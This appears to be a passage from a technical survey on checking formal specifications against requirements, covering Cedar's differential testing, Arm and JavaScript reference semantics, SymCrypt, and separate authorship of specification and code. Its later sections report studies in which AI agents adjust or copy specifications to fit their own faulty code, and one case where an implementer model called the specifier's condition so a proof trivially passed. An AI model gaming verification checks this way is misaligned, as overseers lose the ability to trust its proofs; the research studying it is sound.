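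In one task, a program had to pair up numbers so that the numbers in each pair had no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A blind description would probably have said "not both even", and the difference from the requirement would have been hard to miss. The 191 faulty specifications would be a good test of back-translation because they contain the kind of mistakes models make in practice.

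### Showing the translation to the user

A user can also make the comparison. *nl2spec* (2023), by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, describes a tool that translates sentences into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The tool shows each fragment of the formula beside the words it came from. If a fragment is wrong, the user can edit or delete it, or add another, without rewriting the whole formula. But because the user sees the requirement and the formula together, they may also assume the two match when they don't. The tool's value depends on how well people understand formulas with this kind of help.

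ARTEMIS, by Mendoza and colleagues (2026), relies less on wording. As Amster and colleagues describe it, the tool shows the user sequences of events that distinguish possible meanings, and the user accepts or rejects each sequence. Monty does something similar when two versions of a condition both seem faithful but only one holds for the program. It looks for a case on which the versions give different verdicts and asks the user which verdict is right. In the experiments, a stored correct answer took the user's place, and such questions were rarely useful. With either of the two main models, only 9 of the 416 tasks in the largest set had conflicting versions of which at least one was correct.

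## The view that a verified model should be compared with the production system

Software that people already use can also settle questions about a specification. Its programmers had to decide what it should do in many cases that the requirement doesn't mention, and they rarely wrote those decisions down. Running the software and a formal model on the same inputs can uncover them. If the outputs differ, the code may be wrong, the model may be wrong, or nobody may have decided what should happen.

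Comparing a verified model with the production system is a form of differential testing, the method that exposed CompCert's bugs, except that one of the programs being compared is the specification. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) made this testing part of their routine.

### Cedar's model and its Rust code

Cedar is a language for writing access rules, called policies, that each permit or forbid something. In a sample application for to-do lists, one policy permits people to do anything with a list they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A component called the authorizer allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. Another component, the validator, checks policies in advance against a schema, which describes the application's users, resources and actions.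 It rejects policies that could cause a type error, such as one that tests whether one user is less than another.

The engineers wrote each of these components twice. The Lean version is short and simple and serves as the specification. They proved several properties of it, including that a satisfied forbid policy overrides any permit, that the order of the policies makes no difference, and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. Applications run the Rust version, which has optimisations and detailed error messages but no proof. Because the Lean model is also a working program, the engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results.

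Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways of proving the production code itself. They could have written everything in Lean and compiled it to C, but few programmers know Lean, and the generated C is hard to debug. They could also have verified the Rust code directly, but the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. They settled for proving properties of the model and testing that the production code matches it. This gives weaker assurance than seL4 or IronFleet, where a proof covers the code that runs.

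### Generating the inputs

Each test needs some policies, some data about users and resources, and a request. If software generates these independently, most policies refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests exercise little except error handling. The main generator therefore works in stages:

1. Generate a schema.
2. Generate data that fit the schema.
3. Generate policies and requests that fit the schema and refer to those data.

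Policies like these rarely cause errors, so a second generator uses names from the schema but lets conditions contain type errors. The testing tool favours inputs that reach code it hasn't yet run. The engineers hoped this would also steer the second generator towards valid conditions, so that they could drop the main one. But the main generator still produced more complicated policies and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

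Running every line of code was not enough to make the tests thorough. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions from the main generator were just "true" or "false". The engineers added a generator that builds expressions of many types, and only 9.7 percent of its Boolean expressions were just "true" or "false".

Some parts of Cedar, such as the policy parser, have no Lean model. The engineers use property-based testing for these. For example, they generate a policy, print it as text, parse the text and check that they get the same policy back.

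In 2024, the engineers ran each kind of test for six hours a day. Käldström (2026), in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, says the nightly run takes about 12 hours, and de Moura says it includes about 100 million differential tests. A test takes about 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust, so running both versions on all of them takes only about 20 minutes of processor time. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the team releases a new version only if the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

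### Deciding which side is wrong

Attempts to prove the validator correct revealed four bugs. One, which made the validator run forever on certain inputs, was found because Lean requires a proof that every function finishes. The Rust code apparently had the same bug, since Disselkoen and colleagues list it among those that testing missed.

Testing revealed another 21. (Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, gives a count of 25, but Disselkoen and colleagues describe theirs one by one.) Their descriptions allow a rough division by where the fault lay:

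| Method | Location of the fault | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof attempts | Definition of the validator | 4 |
| Comparing the two versions | Lean model | 1 |
| Comparing the two versions | Rust code | 2 |
| Comparing the two versions | Not stated, only that the versions differed | 7 |
| Property-based testing | Reading, printing and formatting policies | 8 |
| Property-based testing | Validator | 3 |

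A bug shows that the specification was wrong only if it is an error in the model or the design. The four bugs found by proof and one found by comparison were errors of this kind. The same may be true of the seven unassigned differences and of the last three validator bugs, which the engineers found before finishing the validator's proof. The other ten were ordinary programming errors.

When the versions disagree, the engineers need other evidence, such as a published standard, to decide between them. For example, the Lean model wrongly rejected "::", which is a valid way to write the all-zeros internet address. In another case, the engineers traced a difference to a faulty Rust package for reading internet addresses and eventually replaced it with their own code.

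When the model and the production code disagree, a proof can also help engineers decide which to change. According to the release notes in *Update Rust crate cedar-policy-core to v4.10.0* (2025), the Rust validator had been slightly stricter than the model about three operations. The engineers relaxed the Rust code to match, which was safe because they had already proved that the model's looser rules prevent type errors.

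Sometimes the model and the production system disagree on a question that has no single right answer. An early, unreleased version of Cedar could report the size of a piece of text, and the model and the production system gave different results. Text can be measured in bytes, in code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) or in the characters a reader sees. An "é" made from an "e" and a separate accent is three bytes, two code points and one visible character. The engineers decided that the feature would confuse more people than it helped, and removed it. A proof about either the model or the production system would have succeeded without anyone asking which kind of size users wanted.

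Writing a model can raise such questions before there is any code to compare. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that the engineers had to resolve ambiguities in a written proposal for handling dates and times before they could formalise it. Torlak also describes a service that analyses policies, for instance to check whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. Its engineers first verified a Lean version, and in doing so found subtle bugs in how it translated policies into logical formulas. They then rewrote it in Rust for production and still compare the two versions every day.

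### Bugs that escaped

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, which fall into three equal groups:

- **Rare inputs:** Besides the validator that never finished, the Rust code accepted an invalid decimal number and made a mistake in the "in" operation, which checks whether a user or resource belongs to a group.
- **Malformed inputs:** The generators build policies and schemas that are correctly written, so they didn't reveal that the parser crashed on some badly written policies and accepted others, or that another component accepted schemas with unknown attributes.
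- **Untested functions:** Three bugs were in features that the tests never called, such as creating a policy from a template.

The mistake in the "in" operation is the most worrying, because many access rules depend on group membership and both versions included the operation. The comparison would have exposed the mistake if a generator had produced the right input.

Tests also don't protect code that nobody includes in the comparison. Käldström says the millions of saved tests made it feasible to rewrite the authorizer in another language, Go. But Aikido (2026) reports that several versions of the Go library read time-zone offsets backwards, so a rule that opened access at a certain hour could take effect too early. Either the saved tests contained no case that would reveal this, or the Go developers didn't run them on that feature. GitLab (2026) lists a fault in Cedar's add-on for Express,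 a tool for building websites. The add-on used the whole web address to work out what the user was asking for, but Express ignored everything after the question mark, so Cedar could apply its rules correctly to a different request from the one Express handled.

### Testing models of Rust's core library

Hax, a tool from the company Cryspen, translates Rust programs into Lean and other languages so people can prove things about them. Nearly every Rust program calls Rust's core library, for example to find the length of a list. The library is too complicated to translate, so the proofs rely on simplified models of its functions. If a model is wrong, a valid proof may describe a program that behaves differently from the real one.

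Cryspen's *Core-models* explains how the developers check for this. They used to write separate models for each proof language, but now write most of them in Rust, where they can run a model beside the function it describes. If f is the library's function, m is the model and c converts the library's values into the model's, a property-based test checks that

c(f(x)) = m(c(x))

for many generated values of x. The developers require these tests to run every line of the models, apart from a few justified exceptions. Once a week, they also run the tests on mutants of the models. This revealed gaps in the tests for functions such as "min" and "max". When two values count as equal but aren't identical, the model must return the same one as the real function, and this is easy to forget to test.

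These tests would miss a mistake in the translation from Rust to Lean, or in the basic definitions of numbers and sequences that the developers still write by hand in Lean. The developers therefore added equivalence tests. Each one records the result a library function gives for a particular input. Hax translates the test into Lean, where the translated model must give the same result.

Cryspen has equivalence tests only for Lean, and doesn't measure how much of the models those tests cover. The models cover parts of 35 of the core library's 55 modules and include about 20 percent of the items in those modules. Cryspen says the process is too new for anyone to know how well it prevents errors.

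Deciding which side is wrong is easier here than in Cedar, because the model's only purpose is to describe the library. If the two differ, the model is wrong. Even a bug in the library belongs in the model, since a proof about a model without the bug would not apply to the program people run.

### When agreement is misleading

A comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. For example, Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If a forbid policy refers to a document's "pwner" instead of its "owner", Cedar will skip the policy and may allow a request that the policy's author meant to block. The designers chose this behaviour deliberately, and the validator can catch such misspellings in advance. But if the choice were a mistake, the nightly tests would not reveal it, because both versions skip the policy. The theorem that forbid policies override permits would not reveal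 it either, because it applies only to forbid policies that the request satisfies.

Testing for equality also works only if the specification allows a single answer, as Cedar's model does for each request. If it allows several, as when a program may return the shared elements of two arrays in any order, the test must instead check that the program's output is one of the allowed answers.

Checking membership is less useful for finding a specification that is too weak. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, although its specification didn't require this. Every normal run of the code would have passed a membership check, because a specification that allows too much still allows the correct outputs. A working system can show that a specification is too strong by producing a good output that the specification forbids, but a tester needs bad outputs, such as those of a mutant, to show that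 one is too weak.

Old code also has bugs, and engineers who change a model until it agrees with the code may turn those bugs into requirements. In Cedar, for example, the Rust code accepted octal (base 8) numbers in internet addresses and the model didn't. Software that treats a leading zero as a sign of octal reads 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, while other software reads it as 10.0.0.1, so a rule meant for one computer could apply to another. If the engineers had made the model accept octal numbers, it would have agreed with the code, but rules could still have applied to the wrong computer. However, if customers depend on an odd behaviour, correcting it may break their systems, so the engineers have to ask them before deciding that the old code is wrong.

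## Validating formal definitions of instruction sets, languages and cryptographic standards

Cedar's model describes one product, but proofs about many different programs can depend on the same formal definition, called a reference semantics. A proof about a compiler needs a definition of the processor's instructions, a proof about a C program needs a definition of C, and a proof about encryption software needs a definition of the encryption method. An error in such a definition can undermine every proof that uses it. For example, CompCert's definition of PowerPC allowed numbers too large for the instruction.

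Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, argue that researchers and companies should build these definitions together, make them usable for checking the behaviour of real systems, and keep testing them against those systems. One of their examples is a proof that a hypervisor, the software that separates programs sharing a machine, securely contains an untrusted AI component. A proof down to the machine code would need definitions of Rust, the Rust compiler's intermediate language, linking and loading, and the processor. Industry has mostly relied on prose manuals for these, which can't be executed to test whether a system matches them.

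### Specifications that can serve as test oracles

A test oracle is anything that decides whether to accept an observed behaviour. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod call a specification "executable as a test oracle" if a computer can use it to make that decision. If A is the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and b is a behaviour that engineers have recorded, the computer must be able to work out whether

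b ∈ A

The specification doesn't have to predict b. This is useful for processors, which often have several correct ways to behave. Suppose two processors share the memory locations x and y, which both contain 0. The first writes 1 to x and then reads y, while the second writes 1 to y and then reads x. On Arm and Intel processors, both may read 0, because a read can overtake an earlier write to a different location. Programmers can prevent this by putting a barrier instruction between the write and the read.

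| First processor reads | Second processor reads | Without barriers | With barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 0 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |

In one common test of a processor's memory behavior, two memory locations start at zero, and two threads each write 1 to one location and then read the other. Many processors allow both reads to return zero. A simulator that always gives the same result is a poor way to check a chip on this test, because a correct chip may give a different one. A test oracle accepts any result the formal definition allows, and rejects two zeros if each thread has a suitable barrier between its write and its read.

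An oracle can be a set of assertions, a precondition and postcondition, or a program that checks a recording of events. Engineers can write it in an ordinary programming language. They can also generate tests at random, because they don't have to write down the expected result of each one.

Running a system normally doesn't reveal that its specification allows too much, as IronFleet's duplicate requests illustrated. This matters less when the specification describes the processor or language that a program runs on, because the proof then takes the specification as an assumption. If a processor definition allows too much, proofs about programs become harder, but any proof that succeeds still holds on the real chip. If the definition allows too little, a proof may not cover something the chip does, just as QBFT's proof didn't cover everything an attacker could do. Testing with an oracle can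 catch this more dangerous error, because the chip may eventually do something that the definition forbids.

Chip designers, who have to show that a chip meets the definition, and programmers who implement a cryptographic standard face the opposite risk. A definition that allows too much could let a faulty chip or implementation pass.

### Arm's instruction set

Arm designs the processors in most mobile phones. Its manuals for two processor families, v8-A for phones and larger computers and v8-M for small devices, run to more than 6,000 pages. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to turn these manuals into specifications that a computer can run.

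The manuals already described most instructions in pseudocode, an informal programming notation for human readers. Reid's team worked out consistent rules for the notation and wrote software to check and run the roughly 50,000 lines of pseudocode. The first clean-up changed about 12 percent of the lines, mostly to fix slips that would not have confused a person. Some gaps were more serious. In places the pseudocode had only a comment where there should have been code, and the manuals described the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, carrying it out and moving to the next one only in scattered English passages.

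The team then ran Arm's conformance tests, which Arm normally uses on new processors. The 64-bit part of v8-A had more than 11,000 test programs, which executed over 2.5 billion instructions, and v8-M had more than 3,500. The v8-M specification passed all its tests. The v8-A specification passed all the tests of ordinary instructions, but only 98 or 99 percent of the tests in two areas of the system tests. These figures exclude the tests for debugging and for several processors working together, which make up almost half the total, so they don't cover cases like the shared memory example.

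Reid's team also used random sequences of instructions, traced how information flowed between parts of the processor, and compared the specifications with the designs of five processors under development. These methods found errors in the specifications, the tests and the architecture itself:

| Location | Error | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| v8-A or v8-M manual | The English text contradicted the pseudocode | A failed conformance test |
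| v8-M specification | An instruction that reports a memory location's security state had a faulty definition | Random instruction sequences |
| Conformance tests | Many v8-M tests relied on results that the architecture leaves open | Failed conformance tests |
| Conformance tests | A floating-point test never produced the result −0.0 | Recording which lines of the specification the tests ran |
| v8-M security design | Some possible attacks had not occurred to the designers | Tracing information flow |

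The last error is unusual because the specification correctly recorded what the designers had decided. The v8-M design separates secure code from other code. When an interrupt stops secure code, the processor must not leave secret values where the interrupting code can read them, but to save time it delays moving floating-point values to memory. Reid's team tested every combination of starting mode, final mode and whether the program had changed those values for leaks. Across the whole analysis, they found both mistakes in writing down the design and weaknesses in the design itself. Comparing the specification with an existing chip might not have exposed the design weaknesses, because the chip could have had them too.

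Comparing the specification with new processor designs revealed a misunderstanding by Reid's team. Arm labels some instructions UNPREDICTABLE, which lets a processor do almost anything that the program could already do at its level of privilege, short of hanging the machine. The team assumed that a conditional instruction with this label does nothing when its condition is false. The comparison revealed an apparent processor bug, but Arm's architects had recently clarified that the instruction is unpredictable in this case too. Ordinary tests had missed the misunderstanding because it is very hard to write a useful test when almost every result is acceptable.

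*Who guards the guards?* (2017), Reid's follow-up to this project, adds a second, higher-level specification. Processor designers can review it without being experts in formal verification, and software checks the detailed specification against it. The second specification resembles the short security properties that seL4's developers added above their detailed specification.

Arm released a machine-readable version of its v8-A specification in April 2017. In *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017), Reid describes work with the University of Cambridge to translate it into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets that software can convert into definitions for proof assistants. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) presents Sail models of the three architectures. Reid argues that a specification should have many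 users so that one group's corrections reach the others. Previously, each group copied the parts of the manual it needed into its own notation, and corrections often stayed within the group.

The project is good evidence that Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's approach can work at a large scale. But Arm already had thousands of tests, working processors to compare with, and architects who could answer questions. An author who has just written a specification for a new program has none of these.

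### JavaScript and WebAssembly

JavaScript has several independent implementations, called engines, in browsers and other software. The TC39 committee maintains the language's standard, ECMA-262, which describes each operation as numbered steps in structured English. TC39's official conformance suite, *Test262*, contained more than 50,000 test files in May 2025, though the committee doesn't consider its coverage complete.

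The English in the JavaScript standard is regular enough for software to translate most of it into a working interpreter. *JavaScript Language Design and Implementation in Tandem* reports that researchers extracted an interpreter from the 2019 standard and ran 18,064 official tests on it. The interpreter failed 1,709 of them because of nine errors in the standard.

Park, An and colleagues (2021), in *JEST*, used this technique to test the 2020 standard and four engines together:

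1. Generate small JavaScript programs that exercise as much of the standard as possible.
2. Run each program on the interpreter extracted from the standard.
3. Add checks to the program that compare its final state with the interpreter's result.
4. Run the program on all four engines. If only a few engines fail, suspect the engines. If most fail, suspect the standard.

One program compares the number 42 with an object. JavaScript must first convert the object to a simple value, and this object is written so that the conversion raises an error. The standard normally puts a question mark before any step that can raise an error, to show that the error should be passed on. The question mark was missing here, so JavaScript that followed the standard literally would ignore the error and return "false". All the engines raised the error, as programmers would expect. The omission stayed in the standard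 for almost five years.

Park and colleagues checked the suspected errors by hand and found 44 bugs in the engines and 27 in the standard:

| Engines that failed the test | Engine bugs | Bugs in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 |

Every bug that made three or four engines fail was in the standard. These 27 bugs came from six underlying mistakes. People had already reported five of the mistakes, and TC39 confirmed the sixth. JEST found only two bugs in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, and V8 had both because its programmers had followed faulty passages in the standard. An engine that follows the standard closely can therefore disagree with the other engines.

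Since November 2022, software has checked every proposed change to the standard for inconsistent types, and an interpreter extracted from the standard has run all new or changed official tests. These checks would catch a 2020 mistake in the steps for rounding a number. The first step converted the input x to a number n, but two later steps used x, which might still be a piece of text.

The standard for WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers run, includes a formal specification. *Wasm SpecTec* (Breitner and Lindley, 2023) reports that each new feature needs a formal specification, a prose description, an implementation in the reference interpreter and a set of tests. It presents a tool, also called Wasm SpecTec, that generates other versions from a formal specification written once. The group that maintains the standard has since adopted the tool. The generated versions stay consistent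 with each other, but comparing them can't reveal a mistake in their common source, so tests on independently written engines remain important.

### SymCrypt and known-answer tests

SymCrypt is the cryptographic library that Microsoft uses in Windows and its Azure cloud service. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) prove that parts of SymCrypt's Rust code meet specifications written in Lean. They write each specification from the published standard, without adapting it to the Rust code, and try to match the standard line by line.

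One example comes from ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Part of it transforms a list of 256 numbers so that later multiplications are faster. Inside three nested loops, the standard has these steps:

t ← zeta · f[j + len]
f[j + len] ← f[j] − t
f[j] ← f[j] + t

Ho and colleagues' Lean specification has the same loops and steps as the standard, in the same order, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side. If a loop could be simpler, they keep the original and prove separately that the simpler version is equivalent.

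The specifications can also run, though slowly, so they can be checked with known-answer tests, each of which pairs a published input with its correct output. For a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, the pair might be a message and its fingerprint. These tests are especially good at finding errors in cryptography because cryptographic methods scramble their inputs so thoroughly that one wrong step usually changes the whole output. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that AI agents help translate the standards, and that the tests can catch misunderstandings and copying errors. Agents are not allowed to change a specification while working on a proof unless a person approves the change.

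A known-answer test can't show that the standard itself makes mathematical sense, so Ho and colleagues also prove properties of their specifications. They proved that the steps above carry out the mathematical operation that the standard describes only informally, and that ML-KEM fails to recover the right key no more often than the rate given in its standard.

SymCrypt's fast code also uses special processor instructions. Ho and colleagues wrote 122 models of these operations in Rust, mostly by following the processor makers' pseudocode, and stated another 11 as unproved assumptions in Lean. They compared the Rust models with real processors. Thirty of the models are for Arm, although Arm had published its own machine-readable specification years earlier. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod hope shared definitions will make such repeated work unnecessary. Ho and colleagues plan to contribute their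 models to the tool they used so that other projects can benefit.

### The FrodoKEM error

Known-answer tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. *The Prover Is the Judge* gives an example from FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on a key. FrodoKEM encodes a secret message in 64 numbers, called coefficients, and has three main sizes:

| Version | Message length | Bits per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
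| FrodoKEM-640 | 128 bits | 2 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 192 bits | 3 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 256 bits | 4 |

An AI agent wrote an encoding routine that always put two bits in each coefficient. The verifier proved every property it was given, and the smallest version passed its known-answer tests. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

This is closer to a missing specification than a wrong one, although *The Prover Is the Judge* presents it as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The proofs covered only run-time errors, such as out-of-bounds array access, and no formal statement described what the routine should compute. A proof against a specification like SymCrypt's, which takes the number of bits as a parameter, would have failed. If the specification had also fixed the number at two, running that specification on the known-answer tests for the larger versions would have revealed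 the mistake. More tests of the smallest version would not have helped in either case.

The same project had an error in its version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. All the proofs succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also succeeded because it doesn't depend on that order, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have made the same swap and communicated without errors, so only an outside reference, such as OpenSSH or a published key, could reveal the mistake.

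### When the official text is ambiguous or wrong

Known-answer tests and independent implementations help to find disagreements, but somebody must still decide which side is right. At Arm, the architects decide. In the case where the manual's English text contradicted its pseudocode, a conformance test had followed the pseudocode, while Arm's simulator followed the English. Somebody had then changed the test to match the simulator, so by the time Reid's team investigated, the text, the simulator and the test all disagreed with the pseudocode. The architects said that the pseudocode was right, so JEST's rule of suspecting whichever side is outnumbered would have given the wrong answer.

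Slides from ARM Research (2016) call Arm's specification "correct by definition", then raise the question of whether it matches the behaviour of all Arm processors. The architects can decide what a processor should do, but a proof about software has to hold on the chips people own, including any that depart from the specification.

When the committee writing the first JavaScript standard didn't know what should happen in an unusual case, representatives of Netscape and Microsoft each tried it on their own implementation. If the results matched, that became the rule. If not, they discussed it until they agreed. This was practical because websites already depended on the browsers, but it could also make accidental behavior shared by both implementations an official requirement.

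Some gaps in a standard are deliberate. *Exposing Bugs in JavaScript Engines through Test Transplantation and Differential Testing* (2020) explains that the JavaScript standard marks certain behaviour as "implementation-dependent", partly so that engines can run programs faster. A formal definition should also leave this behaviour open. If it required what current engines do, a proof could depend on behaviour that the standard allows later engines to change.

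The official texts of other languages leave too much open by accident. The 190-page official document for P4, a language for programming network switches, says that the conditional statement has "standard syntax and semantics familiar from many programming languages". In *P4-SpecTec*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal definition of P4 and ran it on the main P4 compiler's tests. Over two years, they found 24 bugs in the document and the compiler.

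Lee and colleagues took the disagreements they found to the working group that designs P4. Where the compiler allowed some automatic conversions between types that the document prohibited, the group considered the compiler's behaviour more useful and amended the document. Other questions remain open, and Lee and colleagues left out 24 type-checking tests that depend on them. Leaving them out is better than guessing, because a guess in a formal definition looks as authoritative as a decision. In March 2026, the group agreed to adopt the formal definition as the basis of its official document, on condition that authors maintain both the old and new versions for a time.

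Cryptographers have less freedom to follow existing software. Ho and colleagues treat the published standard as the source of truth. If they found a mistake in it and corrected only their own specification, SymCrypt might be unable to exchange keys with other libraries, so the body that publishes the standard would have to correct it for everyone.

Such questions are harder to settle for C, which many companies use but none controls. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that GCC, a widely used C compiler, treats pointers in two incompatible ways. Its middle stages assume that it matters how a program obtained a memory address, while its final stages treat the address as an ordinary number. Each approach permits different optimisations, and such conflicts can be too difficult to remove once much software depends on them.

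No single company would receive most of the benefit from a better definition of C, and academic grants rarely pay for decades of maintenance. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod therefore want companies, governments and charities to fund the shared definitions together. They estimate the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

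## The view that specification and code need different authors

A new program usually has no existing chips or published keys to check its specification against. Some researchers and engineers would have different people write the specification and the code, each working from the requirement, so that the specification can be compared with the code. A proof that the code matches the specification is then also evidence that both authors understood the requirement the same way.

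When one model writes both the specification and the code, a single misreading can pass every check, and the model can adjust the specification to fit its code if the proof is difficult. Asking the model to review its own work helps only partly. GPT-5.3 Codex approved about a quarter of the faulty specifications it had written for Verus-SpecGym.

In the simplest arrangement, a person writes or approves the specification and then locks it, so an agent can change only the code and the proof. Microsoft has a rule like this for SymCrypt. The lock must also cover every definition and unproved assumption that the specification uses, because an agent could otherwise change what the specification means by redefining a term such as "sorted". Other arrangements use only models. Two agents may work from the same requirement without seeing each other's work, or a team may collect several draft specifications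 and compare them before anybody writes code.

### How faulty code misleads the specification's author

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the writer of a specification can see the code. They collected 1,403 C programs written by people for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. They gave three models each program and its requirement, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

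The proof should fail when the program is wrong. The models produced 1,730 specifications of wrong programs that Frama-C could read, and the program passed verification against 185 of them. In 111 of these cases the specification described what the faulty code did, and in the other 74 it was too weak to exclude the bug. Fewer wrong programs passed with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, but in 27 of the 33 cases where one did, the specification described the faulty code's behavior. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by running them on contest tests, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 150.

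The true risk is probably higher than 185 in 1,730. Frama-C rarely completed a proof for a program with loops, even when the program was correct, and many bad specifications therefore failed to verify for reasons unrelated to the bug. Programs without loops made up about a fifth of the wrong programs but accounted for 76 of the 111 misled specifications. Better provers may verify more of the wrong programs with loops against bad specifications.

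One contest problem shows why it is tempting to copy a specification from the code. A shape starts as a single cell and grows by a ring of neighbouring cells at each step, and the task is to compute how many cells the n-th shape has. A correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 received only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also received the requirement, it defined the number step by step, as the requirement does, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula gives the same result. The copied specification was easy to prove because it only repeated the code's formula, so a wrong formula would have passed just as easily.

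Wang and colleagues also tried a partial separation, in which the model worked out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone before seeing the code. Out of 2,709 attempts on wrong programs, this raised the number of specifications they classed as correct only from 676 to 680. Rounds of repair raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, perhaps because further repairs moved its specifications towards the faulty code. This was a weak test of separation because the same model did both steps and could revise the precondition and postcondition after seeing the code. Locking those conditions beforehand would have prevented any such drift.

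Hiding the code also leads to fewer proofs. On correct programs, 18 percent of attempts led to a proof when the models had the requirement and the code, but only 9 percent when they had the requirement and the names and types of the inputs. Much of this drop is avoidable. A proof about a loop usually needs a statement that every pass preserves, like the one in Hoare's division example, and nobody can write that for a loop they haven't seen. A second author could add such statements later without changing the postcondition.

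### Supplying the specification

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, sometimes gives the code's author a finished specification. One report is about the plotting library Matplotlib cutting off parts of certain histograms. The specification for this problem requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and to touch at least one point on each side.

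Claude Opus 4.8 worked on all 500 reports under several conditions. A report counts as resolved if the model's change passes tests the model hasn't seen. For conditions with a verifier, the figure is an average over three verifiers.

| What the model had or did | Reports resolved |
|---|---|
| The report only | 85.0% |
| Wrote its own specification and tried to prove its code against it | 84.8% |
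| Knew which files and functions to change | 88.2% |
| Received a correct specification | 95.1% |

The model did no better when it wrote its own specification, but it scored about ten points higher when given a correct one. Part of that gain came from learning which functions mattered, though most of it remained after Ma and colleagues accounted for this.

The result mainly shows the value of a correct specification, though it is often read as a case for separate authors. The pipeline that produced the supplied specifications had access to the correct change and the hidden tests, which a separate author with only the report would not have had. When Claude wrote specifications from the report and the existing code, a panel of three model auditors passed only 56 percent of them. The most common fault, in 42.5 percent, was that the specification covered only some of the functions that needed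 to change.

Having someone else write the code would not expose most of these gaps. If a specification doesn't mention a function, any version of that function passes, whoever wrote it. Having a second author can reveal a misreading or a rule nobody asked for, because separately written code will probably violate the specification at that point. Somebody usually has to compare the specification with a second one to find a missing condition.

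### Two agents and one requirement

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, used a proof to make such a comparison. The requirements were the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials. The experiment went as follows:

1. One model, the Specifier, reads the criteria and extracts the numerical limits, such as a minimum age. Software combines them into a Dafny condition.
2. Another model, the Implementer, reads the same text and extracts its own limits. It learns the names and types of the Specifier's variables, but not the limits.
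3. The Implementer writes a routine that decides whether a patient is eligible.
4. Dafny tries to prove that the routine always gives the same answer as the Specifier's condition.

Because step 4 requires equal answers, the proof fails if either model misses a limit. In an earlier version, both models had received the same list of limits that somebody had already extracted. Verification then succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, which proved very little, since the models had nothing left to disagree about. When each model read the text for itself, agreement was much rarer:

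| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | Missed limits | Contradictory limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Agreement also fell as the criteria grew longer. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the two readings matched for 33 of 42 documents with up to three limits, but for only 2 of 13 with eight or more.

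The instructions caused an unknown share of these disagreements. Maji told the Specifier to keep to the literal wording and the Implementer to infer limits from the trial's clinical intent, so the two could differ even if both followed their instructions. The difference in instructions also makes it impossible to tell whether GPT-4.1 nano did so badly as Implementer because it is a weaker model or because inferring limits is harder than following the literal wording. Nobody established the right limits for each trial, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the agreed specifications were correct.

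Maji checked the 144 agreed results for two other problems. Software made altered versions of each specification's logic, for example by shifting a limit or reversing a comparison, and Dafny had to reject them all. One specification failed because no patient could ever satisfy it, although both models had agreed on it. In another case GPT-4.1 nano, as Implementer, found no numerical limits in the text, so its routine called the Specifier's condition and returned the answer. The proof succeeded because it compared the condition with itself. A search for the condition's name caught this, but it would miss a less direct copy. A safer design would deny the Implementer access to the specification until the code is finished.

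### Drafting in two languages

Comparing independent specifications before anyone writes code is an old idea. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which two independently written formal specifications were checked mathematically for consistency. Another project used three specification languages, but one person wrote all the specifications, so Knight and Leveson called the independence "syntactic only".

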